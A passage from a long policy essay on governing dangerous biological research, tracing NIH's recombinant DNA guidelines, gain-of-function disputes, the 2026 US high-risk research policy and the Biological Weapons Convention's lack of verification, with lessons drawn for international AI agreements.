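In June 1976, NIH turned the statement into detailed guidelines that relied on physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practices, to P4, an isolated unit with airlocks, sealed cabinets and exit showers. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survives poorly in the gut. EK2 required a disabled strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required a strain that met the same limit, confirmed by tests in animals and people.

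NIH wanted both physical and biological containment because biological containment made a small spill nearly harmless but could not make up for a large one. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. If someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about ten cells could be expected to pass the DNA on. If they spilled a ten-litre tank, the number would be about 100,000. The guidelines set a ten-litre limit on cultures of organisms known to make harmful products.

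Researchers could make up for a less secure lab by using a bacterial strain less able to survive outside it. For random fragments of primate DNA, the guidelines called for P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. Bird DNA needed P3 with EK2, and frog DNA generally needed only P2 with EK2. The ranking was based on a plausible guess that viruses hidden in an animal's DNA are more likely to infect humans if the animal is closely related to us. NIH also banned six kinds of experiment, including the transfer of genes for the most potent toxins and the deliberate release of altered organisms.

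NIH enforced its rules through its grants and did not send inspectors. The researcher proposed a containment level, a university committee checked the laboratory, and NIH's reviewers checked the plan before NIH funded it. A researcher who broke the rules could lose the grant. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants and had to give up his department chairmanship after he went abroad in 1980 and tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients without his university's permission. The committees still exist, and NIH (2026) still describes the guidelines as "a term and condition of award" in its August comparison of old and new rules.

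The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research did not bind drug companies that spent their own money, because those companies had signed no grant terms and NIH had no power to regulate them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s to bind everyone, but many biologists lobbied against them and none passed. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, since an accident would have brought lawsuits and probably a harsh new law. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. Britain used its workplace safety law to require all laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities of such work. The American gap for industry was therefore avoidable, and it came from relying on grant terms instead of law.

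NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979 onwards, as evidence suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than feared. In 1977 specialists in gut infections had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. The same year, researchers discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, which made it less likely that a bacterium would accidentally produce a working animal protein. To test the original fear directly, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions.

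Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to a recombinant organism from this research. Watson thought this proved the restrictions had been a waste of time. He may have been right about the hazard, because relaxing the rules did no visible harm either. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and finding out inconvenienced biologists for only a few years.

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes rules that would cover all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The current guidelines apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules, so a laboratory growing an unmodified natural pathogen can fall outside them. The new rules would still be a condition of NIH funding.

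### What the meeting left out

Berg and the other organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, excluding biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, although the question went well beyond their expertise. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the participants to arsonists who form their own fire brigade.

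The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, was starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Berg defended the omission in a 2008 essay for Nature, arguing that time was short and a wider agenda would have made agreement much harder. This is partly fair, and a discussion in California could hardly have stopped a secret military programme whose scientists needed no NIH grants. But scientists' rules were better suited to the question of altering human beings, which biologists left for later meetings that had even less influence over the people concerned.

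In December 2015 an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to the practice. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired the summit. Three years later, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public.

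A scientific community can restrain people who care about its good opinion and expect to be found out, but He Jiankui seems to have expected admiration. He had taken leave from his university, raised money elsewhere and used a forged ethics approval. The editing tool, CRISPR, was cheap and widely available, unlike the methods of 1974. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting gene-edited embryos but carried no real penalties, so a court convicted him in 2019 of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. The sentence and condemnation from scientists around the world may have deterred imitators, but they came too late for the children, who carry the edits for life and could pass them on.

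### The ferret experiments

Much of the fear of recombinant DNA concerned accidents that might never have been possible. Gain-of-function research is a harder case because some researchers deliberately give a dangerous microbe a new ability. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for in wild birds. Critics replied that the two scientists had created the danger they were warning about.

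By then the experiments were over, so the dispute was about whether to publish the papers in full. In late 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions but leave out the details of the method. This proved impractical because vaccine researchers and health officials in several countries had good reason to see the details, and nobody had a way to share them with hundreds of people while keeping them from everyone else. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The board then changed its mind after reviewing revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Meanwhile, the Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive export and required him to apply for a licence before sending it to the journal. He got the licence, and both papers appeared in full in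 2012.

Flu researchers also tried to follow the example of 1974. In January 2012 they announced a voluntary 60-day halt, which lasted about a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two new policies a month after the halt ended. Berg and his colleagues had stopped before anyone did the experiment. The flu researchers stopped after two laboratories had succeeded, so their halt allowed time to write rules but could not undo the results.

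### From a funding pause to a ban

The rules began with a 2012 US policy that told federal agencies to review certain types of experiment on a list of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. In 2014 the government extended similar duties to universities. A list is easy to follow because a laboratory can tell whether it holds a named agent, but it leaves out anything its writers did not think of. Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) pointed out that the list did not include the viruses behind SARS and MERS, two deadly respiratory diseases.

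In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop too. The pause affected about twenty projects, though NIH let roughly half resume.

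Two estimates from this period show how far apart the experts were. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of such work, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in biosecurity, started from records of high-containment laboratories, where workers had caught infections about twice in every 1,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic, if the virus spread easily, at between 5 and 60 percent:

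0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about one per 830

They multiplied this by the possible death toll and estimated that each year of the work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than average, with vaccinated staff and extra barriers, and calculated that a worker there would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates of the probability differ by a factor of more than three million. NIH could settle its question about the tumour virus by experiment, but the decisive test here would require releasing the pathogen among people.

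In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, ended the pause and set up a panel of anonymous members to review proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. NIH decided which proposals to send and sent very few. Covid then made the subject political, because NIH had paid for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, where the pandemic began, and people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. In 2022 scientists at Boston University drew criticism for combining parts of two strains of the Covid virus. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, university officials said the rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding.

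In May 2024, the Biden administration replaced the rules with a set covering many more pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the new rules as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave them an A minus and found them "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, although he was disappointed that the public would not learn details of the risky projects. He and two co-authors later argued that the policy would bring strong oversight and concrete rules, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously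 supported the order, but other researchers thought its wording was too vague.

### The policy of July 2026

The order allowed 120 days for the replacement, which took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It gives up the list of microbes and covers any biological agent that can cause harm. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society. The seven are:

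- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, as American scientists have done with the influenza virus of 1918

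Researchers must judge their own proposals against these outcomes and sign a statement of the result. If a project might lead to one of them, the researcher and a university committee write an assessment of risks and benefits, and a single federal board of outside experts and officials reviews it. The board should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or for urgent national security work. It makes a recommendation to the funding agency, reports publicly once a year, and may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work raises no concern. The government must publish the members' names, which addresses a long-standing complaint. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has presented the board as ending a system in which funding agencies judged their own work.

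A researcher whose work may have crossed into the forbidden category must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report this can lose current federal grants and be barred from new ones in the life sciences for up to five years. The university can face the same penalties for its staff's violations. Grant terms will also make compliance a condition of payment under the federal law on false claims, so a false statement about compliance could lead to a fraud case.

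Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries the government lists as "of concern", or by listed institutions and individuals elsewhere abroad. They may fund potentially threatening work in other countries with weak oversight only after checking that the institution can supervise it properly. Purely computational biology remains lawful unless it involves a listed foreign entity, and the White House will convene a group to monitor this work (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

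Agencies have been slow to carry out the policy. They had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, though another passage of the same document allows 180. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged would stay paused until the board and the guidance were in place. In September, according to the Pandora Report (2026), the biosafety specialists David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were asking colleagues to improve their own draft of what the guidance should contain. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still told them to watch for the guidance and described the flagged projects as paused.

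### Clear standard or vague ban

HHS and NIH defend the ban by arguing that some experiments are too dangerous to do at all. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya calls it the first explicit prohibition on research that can endanger American lives. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, HHS's preparedness office (ASPR) adds that the ban replaces several "complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard and is not intended to impede basic research or the development of vaccines and drugs. There is some historical support for the agencies' argument. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from about 1950 that most specialists suspect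 it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

The policy's claim to clarity is less convincing. A project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is forbidden, one that could "potentially" have it goes to the board, and one where experts think it possible but highly unlikely is neither forbidden nor sent to the board. The policy attaches no probabilities to these words, whereas nuclear inspectors have a specific figure to debate, 8 kg of plutonium. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between forbidden and potentially forbidden research "ambiguous as written" and warned that banning swaths of research would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should instead invest in safer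 facilities and training.

Lipsitch has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade, so his doubts count for more than those of people whose grants are at stake. He thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a Science report quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said she believes the government wants to discourage infectious disease research. She pointed out that researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. That makes it harder to justify a policy that can punish scientists for failing to recognise an unexpected result.

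NIH has paused 40 projects since 2025, according to Huxiu, which carried a Chinese translation of the Science report. About half concern tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using a pathogen. NIH chose these projects under the executive order, before the new definitions existed, so the board may yet release many of them. Still, the pauses show that cautious officials will stop projects like these when they have a broad phrase to interpret.

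Not everyone outside the government objects. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Martonicz (2026) found infection-control practitioners on both sides. One praised the emphasis on oversight and transparency, while another asked which gap in the existing safeguards the new board was meant to fill.

Part of the argument is over how to write a rule for organisms that do not exist yet. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The old list omitted SARS. A rule based on consequences can in principle cover any organism, but someone has to predict those consequences, and a university with five years of funding at risk will tend to predict the worst.

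### Where the money stops

All these US policies, from 1976 to 2026, work mainly by attaching conditions to money. A government can set these conditions quickly, without waiting for a legislature, and change them when the science changes. But they apply only to people who want the money. The 2026 policy states in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law, and it leaves private funding to a working group.

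A university that accepts federal money for the life sciences must now check all its life-sciences work and report any dangerous privately funded projects once a year. Under this rule, the government would probably have learned of the Boston University study sooner if reviewers had judged it potentially dangerous, but the funding ban still would not have covered it. Companies without federal grants are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures and warned that refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. The new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA also bind only recipients of federal money, a gap that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close. Congress already requires anyone who holds certain listed pathogens to register and pass security checks, whoever pays for the work, but the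 law mainly regulates who may possess a microbe and does little to restrict what they may try with it.

Cutting off money abroad also has a drawback: a funder that stops paying loses its right to ask questions about the work. When NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks from the Wuhan research it had helped to pay for, the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not hand them over. In 2023 HHS barred the institute from US funding for ten years, the strongest penalty it had. The ban on work in countries of concern keeps American money out of risky experiments there, but other governments can still pay for them, and American officials will know less about them.

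The biologists of 1974 had unusual advantages. Only a few dozen laboratories could do the experiments, most answered to the same funder, and a pause of some months did little harm to their work. They could relax rules that proved too strict, and did so after testing the danger on mice. If the rules had been too lax, a weakened gut bacterium would probably have done limited damage before anyone tightened them. With a pandemic virus, tightening the rules after an escape would be too late, and thousands of laboratories now have the basic skills. By 2008, Berg saw the advantage of a shared funder disappearing. In an essay that year, he urged publicly funded scientists to agree on rules with the wider public as early as possible, because it would be too late once companies dominated a field.

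## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

Grant conditions cannot restrain a government that pays its own scientists to make weapons. The main rule against this is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in March 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 members, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that none has ever used its right to withdraw on three months' notice.

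The BWC has no inspectors because the Soviet Union refused them and the other sponsors did not think them important enough to insist on. Britain's 1969 draft provided for international investigations if a country complained of a biological attack. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban on condition that the verification provisions were removed, and Britain and the United States conceded. British officials already doubted that anyone could verify such a ban. President Nixon had closed the American biological weapons programme in 1969 because he had concluded that such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

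### What the treaty bans and how members answer for it

Article I defines the biological agents and toxins it bans by their purpose instead of listing them. Members must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them in "types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep anthrax, and a clinic may inject botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, but nobody may fill a warehouse with dried anthrax spores. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* explains that the article does not mention the use of biological weapons because the negotiators did not want to duplicate the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Later conferences of the members declared that the ban also covers use.

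Because the convention defines what it bans by purpose, it needs no amendment when somebody invents a new organism. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls the definition "resilient and future-proof" for this reason, but describes the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. In defensive research, for example, a government that wants to test gas masks against anthrax needs spores in the form an attacker would use, and a few grams made for that test are identical to a few grams made for a weapon.

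Since 1987 members have agreed to exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures, due each April, which cover their laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. For most of that time fewer than half of the members submitted one, and nobody checks the contents. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, described a rising trend in submissions in August 2025, according to CBW Events, the analyst Richard Guthrie's newsletter from the meetings. The forms are out of date. They were last revised in 2011, according to a United Nations briefing, the year before biologists published the CRISPR method of gene editing.

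A member that suspects another of cheating can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Only Russia has ever complained to the Council. In 2022 it alleged that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and proposed an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Russia's evidence was poor, but a well-founded complaint against any of the five permanent members would face a veto too.

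Wasil and colleagues note that the convention's Implementation Support Unit began in 2006 with three staff. The members added a fourth post in 2022. The whole convention, including meetings, costs its members roughly $2 million a year. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, and a regular budget of more than €400 million, over a third of which pays for safeguards. But in June 2026 the European Union expressed alarm, in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August, because more than half of its members had not yet paid their contributions.

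### Why germs are hard to inspect

More money would not give the BWC an equivalent of nuclear accounting, because bacteria multiply. A 1,000-litre tank holds a million times as many cells as one millilitre of equally dense culture. A million is about 2²⁰, so the smaller culture has to double 20 times to fill the tank. If the bacteria divide every half-hour, that takes

20 × 30 minutes = 10 hours

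Technicians move the culture through several tanks of increasing size, which might take a few days. No laboratory's records would reveal the loss of a millilitre. A country could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it from a vial in a freezer.

The equipment also has ordinary uses. Vaccine makers and breweries use large fermentation tanks. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA in August 2026, recalls that early efforts at control even considered restrictions on breweries. Steam and disinfectant can clean a tank within hours. Sensitive tests may still find traces of a pathogen's DNA, but traces of anthrax have an innocent explanation at a plant that makes anthrax vaccine. Enriched uranium particles are harder to explain in a country that has declared no enrichment.

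Companies have their own reason to keep inspectors out. A drug firm may have spent years breeding the microbe that makes its product, and an inspector who swabs a surface could carry away living cells containing the microbe's complete genetic code.

Inspectors can still uncover a hidden biological weapons program if they have enough power and time. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. Its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kg a year, and some 17 tonnes were missing. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. It admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. Tracking the growth medium worked, but it took four years in a defeated country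 under sanctions, and the inspectors had powers far beyond what any government would accept in a treaty. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not become a full member until 1991.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 and soon began to expand its biological weapons work. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat came to employ more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues, and produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, some for delivery by intercontinental missile. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), Biopreparat's scientists also turned the Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, into a weapon.

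Outsiders got their first strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but several respected American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992. They mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 km away. Tainted meat could not have produced that pattern. The team thought less than a gram of spores might have caused the outbreak.

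Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where the Soviets had removed or disguised much of the equipment. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and later described the programme in public.

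President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end that April. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that there was an offensive programme.

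Wasil and colleagues blame the BWC's failure to detect all this on its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. Inspectors would at least have made it much harder to pass off dozens of weapons sites as a medical industry. Some former Soviet biologists also explained the cheating by saying that intelligence officers had told them the Americans were probably doing the same, since a treaty without verification made no sense otherwise. That may be an excuse, but the United States had in fact stopped and could not prove it to a suspicious rival.

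### The protocol of 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, a panel of government experts studied possible verification measures. In January 1995 a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a legally binding protocol to the treaty. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and highest-security laboratories, among other sites. A new international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites each year and could have investigated suspected violations at short notice. The host could have covered equipment or papers unrelated to the treaty during a visit.

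On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", so a clean report might give false confidence. The United States also had more biotechnology companies and biodefence laboratories than any other country, so it expected to receive many of the visits and to risk the most secrets. It also feared that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack Western export controls.

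Supporters, including most of America's European allies, thought visits would be useful even though they did not expect a visiting team to find a weapon. A government with something to hide would have to keep false records at every declared site, they argued, and a discrepancy could justify a closer look. They also noted that American negotiators, under pressure from the drug industry, had helped limit the visits that Washington now called too weak. Mahley was probably right that a determined cheat could have escaped detection, but his objections did much less to settle whether the protocol was better than nothing.

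In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, officials had bought commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The government had not reported these projects to the other BWC members. It said they were defensive, which may well be true, but other countries had no way to check. That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. BWC members decide by consensus, so a majority could not continue the talks over American objections.

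### The Working Group and its deadline

Formal work on verification did not resume until 2022, when a conference of the members set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists its seven topics: peaceful cooperation, new science, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country that suffers an attack, and the convention's organisation and funding. The group was also to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and the other to help poorer countries use biology peacefully.

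President Trump seemed to reverse American policy in September 2025, when he promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the BWC. Russia called the idea "brilliant". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) found no further action ten weeks later. It urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and not to dwell on the technology, since no expert expected AI to solve the problem alone. AI might well help analysts compare reports, trade records and scientific papers. But as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out, it cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to.

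The Working Group missed its target of finishing in 2025. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reported that the members' annual meeting that December opened and closed on the same day after procedural objections by Russia. The group met again from 17 to 21 August 2026. On the opening day, delegates refused in public to accept sentences they had accepted in private, but the group made better progress after that. By the end, the support unit counted 93.5 percent of the draft report as formally or informally agreed, but every agreement is provisional until all the members accept the whole text.

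Delegates agreed on the section on confidence-building measures and much of the plan for the scientific mechanism, which would report to members every year. They also agreed on almost all of a list of possible topics for future talks on verification. Those talks would take place in another working group, so even complete success in 2026 would not produce any inspectors. The United States questioned whether any eventual arrangement should be legally binding.

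Trade remained the hardest subject. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that insist on their right to refuse exports. Delegates also disagreed about who may contribute to a fund for poorer members and to what extent the new bodies should decide by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", quoted in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

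The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the opening meeting that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. At their annual meeting, planned for 14 to 16 December, members are supposed to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference, which will receive the group's report.

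### Whether the norm has worked

Guthrie sees an "underlying success" behind these troubles, because biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and he credits much of this to the BWC. No government today admits to having such weapons or defends their use. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having programmes and has raised concerns about a few other countries, including China. Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say* describes American officials questioning their Chinese counterparts in 2019 about experiments with marine toxins in military laboratories. Even if all these suspicions were correct, only a few of the dozens of states able to develop biological weapons would have programmes.

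Without inspections, nobody can know how many biological weapons programmes exist. A count based on official declarations in 1985 would have missed those of the Soviet Union, which it would have listed as compliant, and South Africa, which had belonged to the BWC since 1975 and ran a secret programme in the 1980s. The lack of withdrawals from the BWC proves little, because a government that cheats on a treaty without inspectors has no need to leave it. North Korea left the NPT after inspectors had caught it cheating.

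The small number of known programmes may also owe more to the weapons' drawbacks than to the treaty. Lewis considers them easy to make but unpredictable, hard to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. Nixon gave them up before the treaty existed.

The norm probably has some effect. Governments deny having these weapons, and a weapon that must stay secret is of little use for threatening an enemy and awkward to train an army with. These drawbacks may well deter a government with only a mild interest in germ warfare, but they did not deter the Soviet Union.

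### What writers on AI have concluded

Several studies of possible AI treaties use the BWC as a warning. Wasil and colleagues conclude from it that an international AI agreement will need robust verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the convention as "notoriously violated". The convention's history supports the warning but also shows how hard verification is to achieve. The negotiators in 1971 knew that their treaty lacked it, and later negotiators spent six years, until 2001, trying to add it. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if AI is hard to inspect for the same reasons biology is.

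Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think arms control for military AI probably faces worse problems than the BWC. They attribute the BWC's trouble to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the dual-use nature of the work. Military AI has all of these, and software is also intangible and changes quickly. They still favour arms control, and want AI researchers to develop verification tools before governments need them. Lewis sees similar difficulties and is more sceptical. He calls international AI agreements premature, since nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds, and would rather amend existing treaties such as the BWC.

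Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) sometimes cite the BWC more favourably. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for verifying compliance. The nuclear and chemical treaties provide for inspections, but the BWC does not, so it is a precedent only for the ban itself. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* more cautiously offers past treaties as evidence that governments have done similar things "to some extent".

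*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. That drop is too large to dismiss, even though the count gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the NPT. Wan and colleagues fear that military AI will follow "the BWC path" of signed treaties, voluntary reports and no checks.

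Wan and colleagues recommend copying the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Its sponsors left a deadlocked UN forum, set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so that no country had a veto. The ban attracted 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues expect such standards to spread eventually. For AI, the absence of the same three countries would matter even more, since the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

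## Why biological knowledge alone has not been enough

Neither the funding rules nor the Biological Weapons Convention hindered Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. Aum took no research grants, and the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. It had thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and laboratories under Seiichi Endo, who had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. In 1990 its members drove around Tokyo spraying what they took to be botulinum toxin, and in 1993 they released anthrax from the roof of a building there. As far as anyone knows, these attacks made nobody ill. Scientists who later examined a sample from the building found an anthrax strain that vets use to vaccinate animals.

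Aum had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its failures with germs are hard to reconcile with the common view that biotechnology is widely available knowledge that anyone can use.

### Skill that written instructions leave out

Much laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A protocol may include instructions to mix gently or to wait until the cells look healthy, but a beginner does not know what either means. The sociologist Harry Collins documented the same problem in physics in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

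Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, found the same difficulty in weapons programmes. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed scientists who had worked on the Soviet and American programmes. In the 1980s, a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, received written procedures for an anthrax weapon that military laboratories had already developed. The factory still needed experienced people from other sites and several years of work before it could make the weapon. She argues that the skill required belongs to teams more than to individuals, so a programme loses it when people leave or when secrecy stops colleagues from talking.

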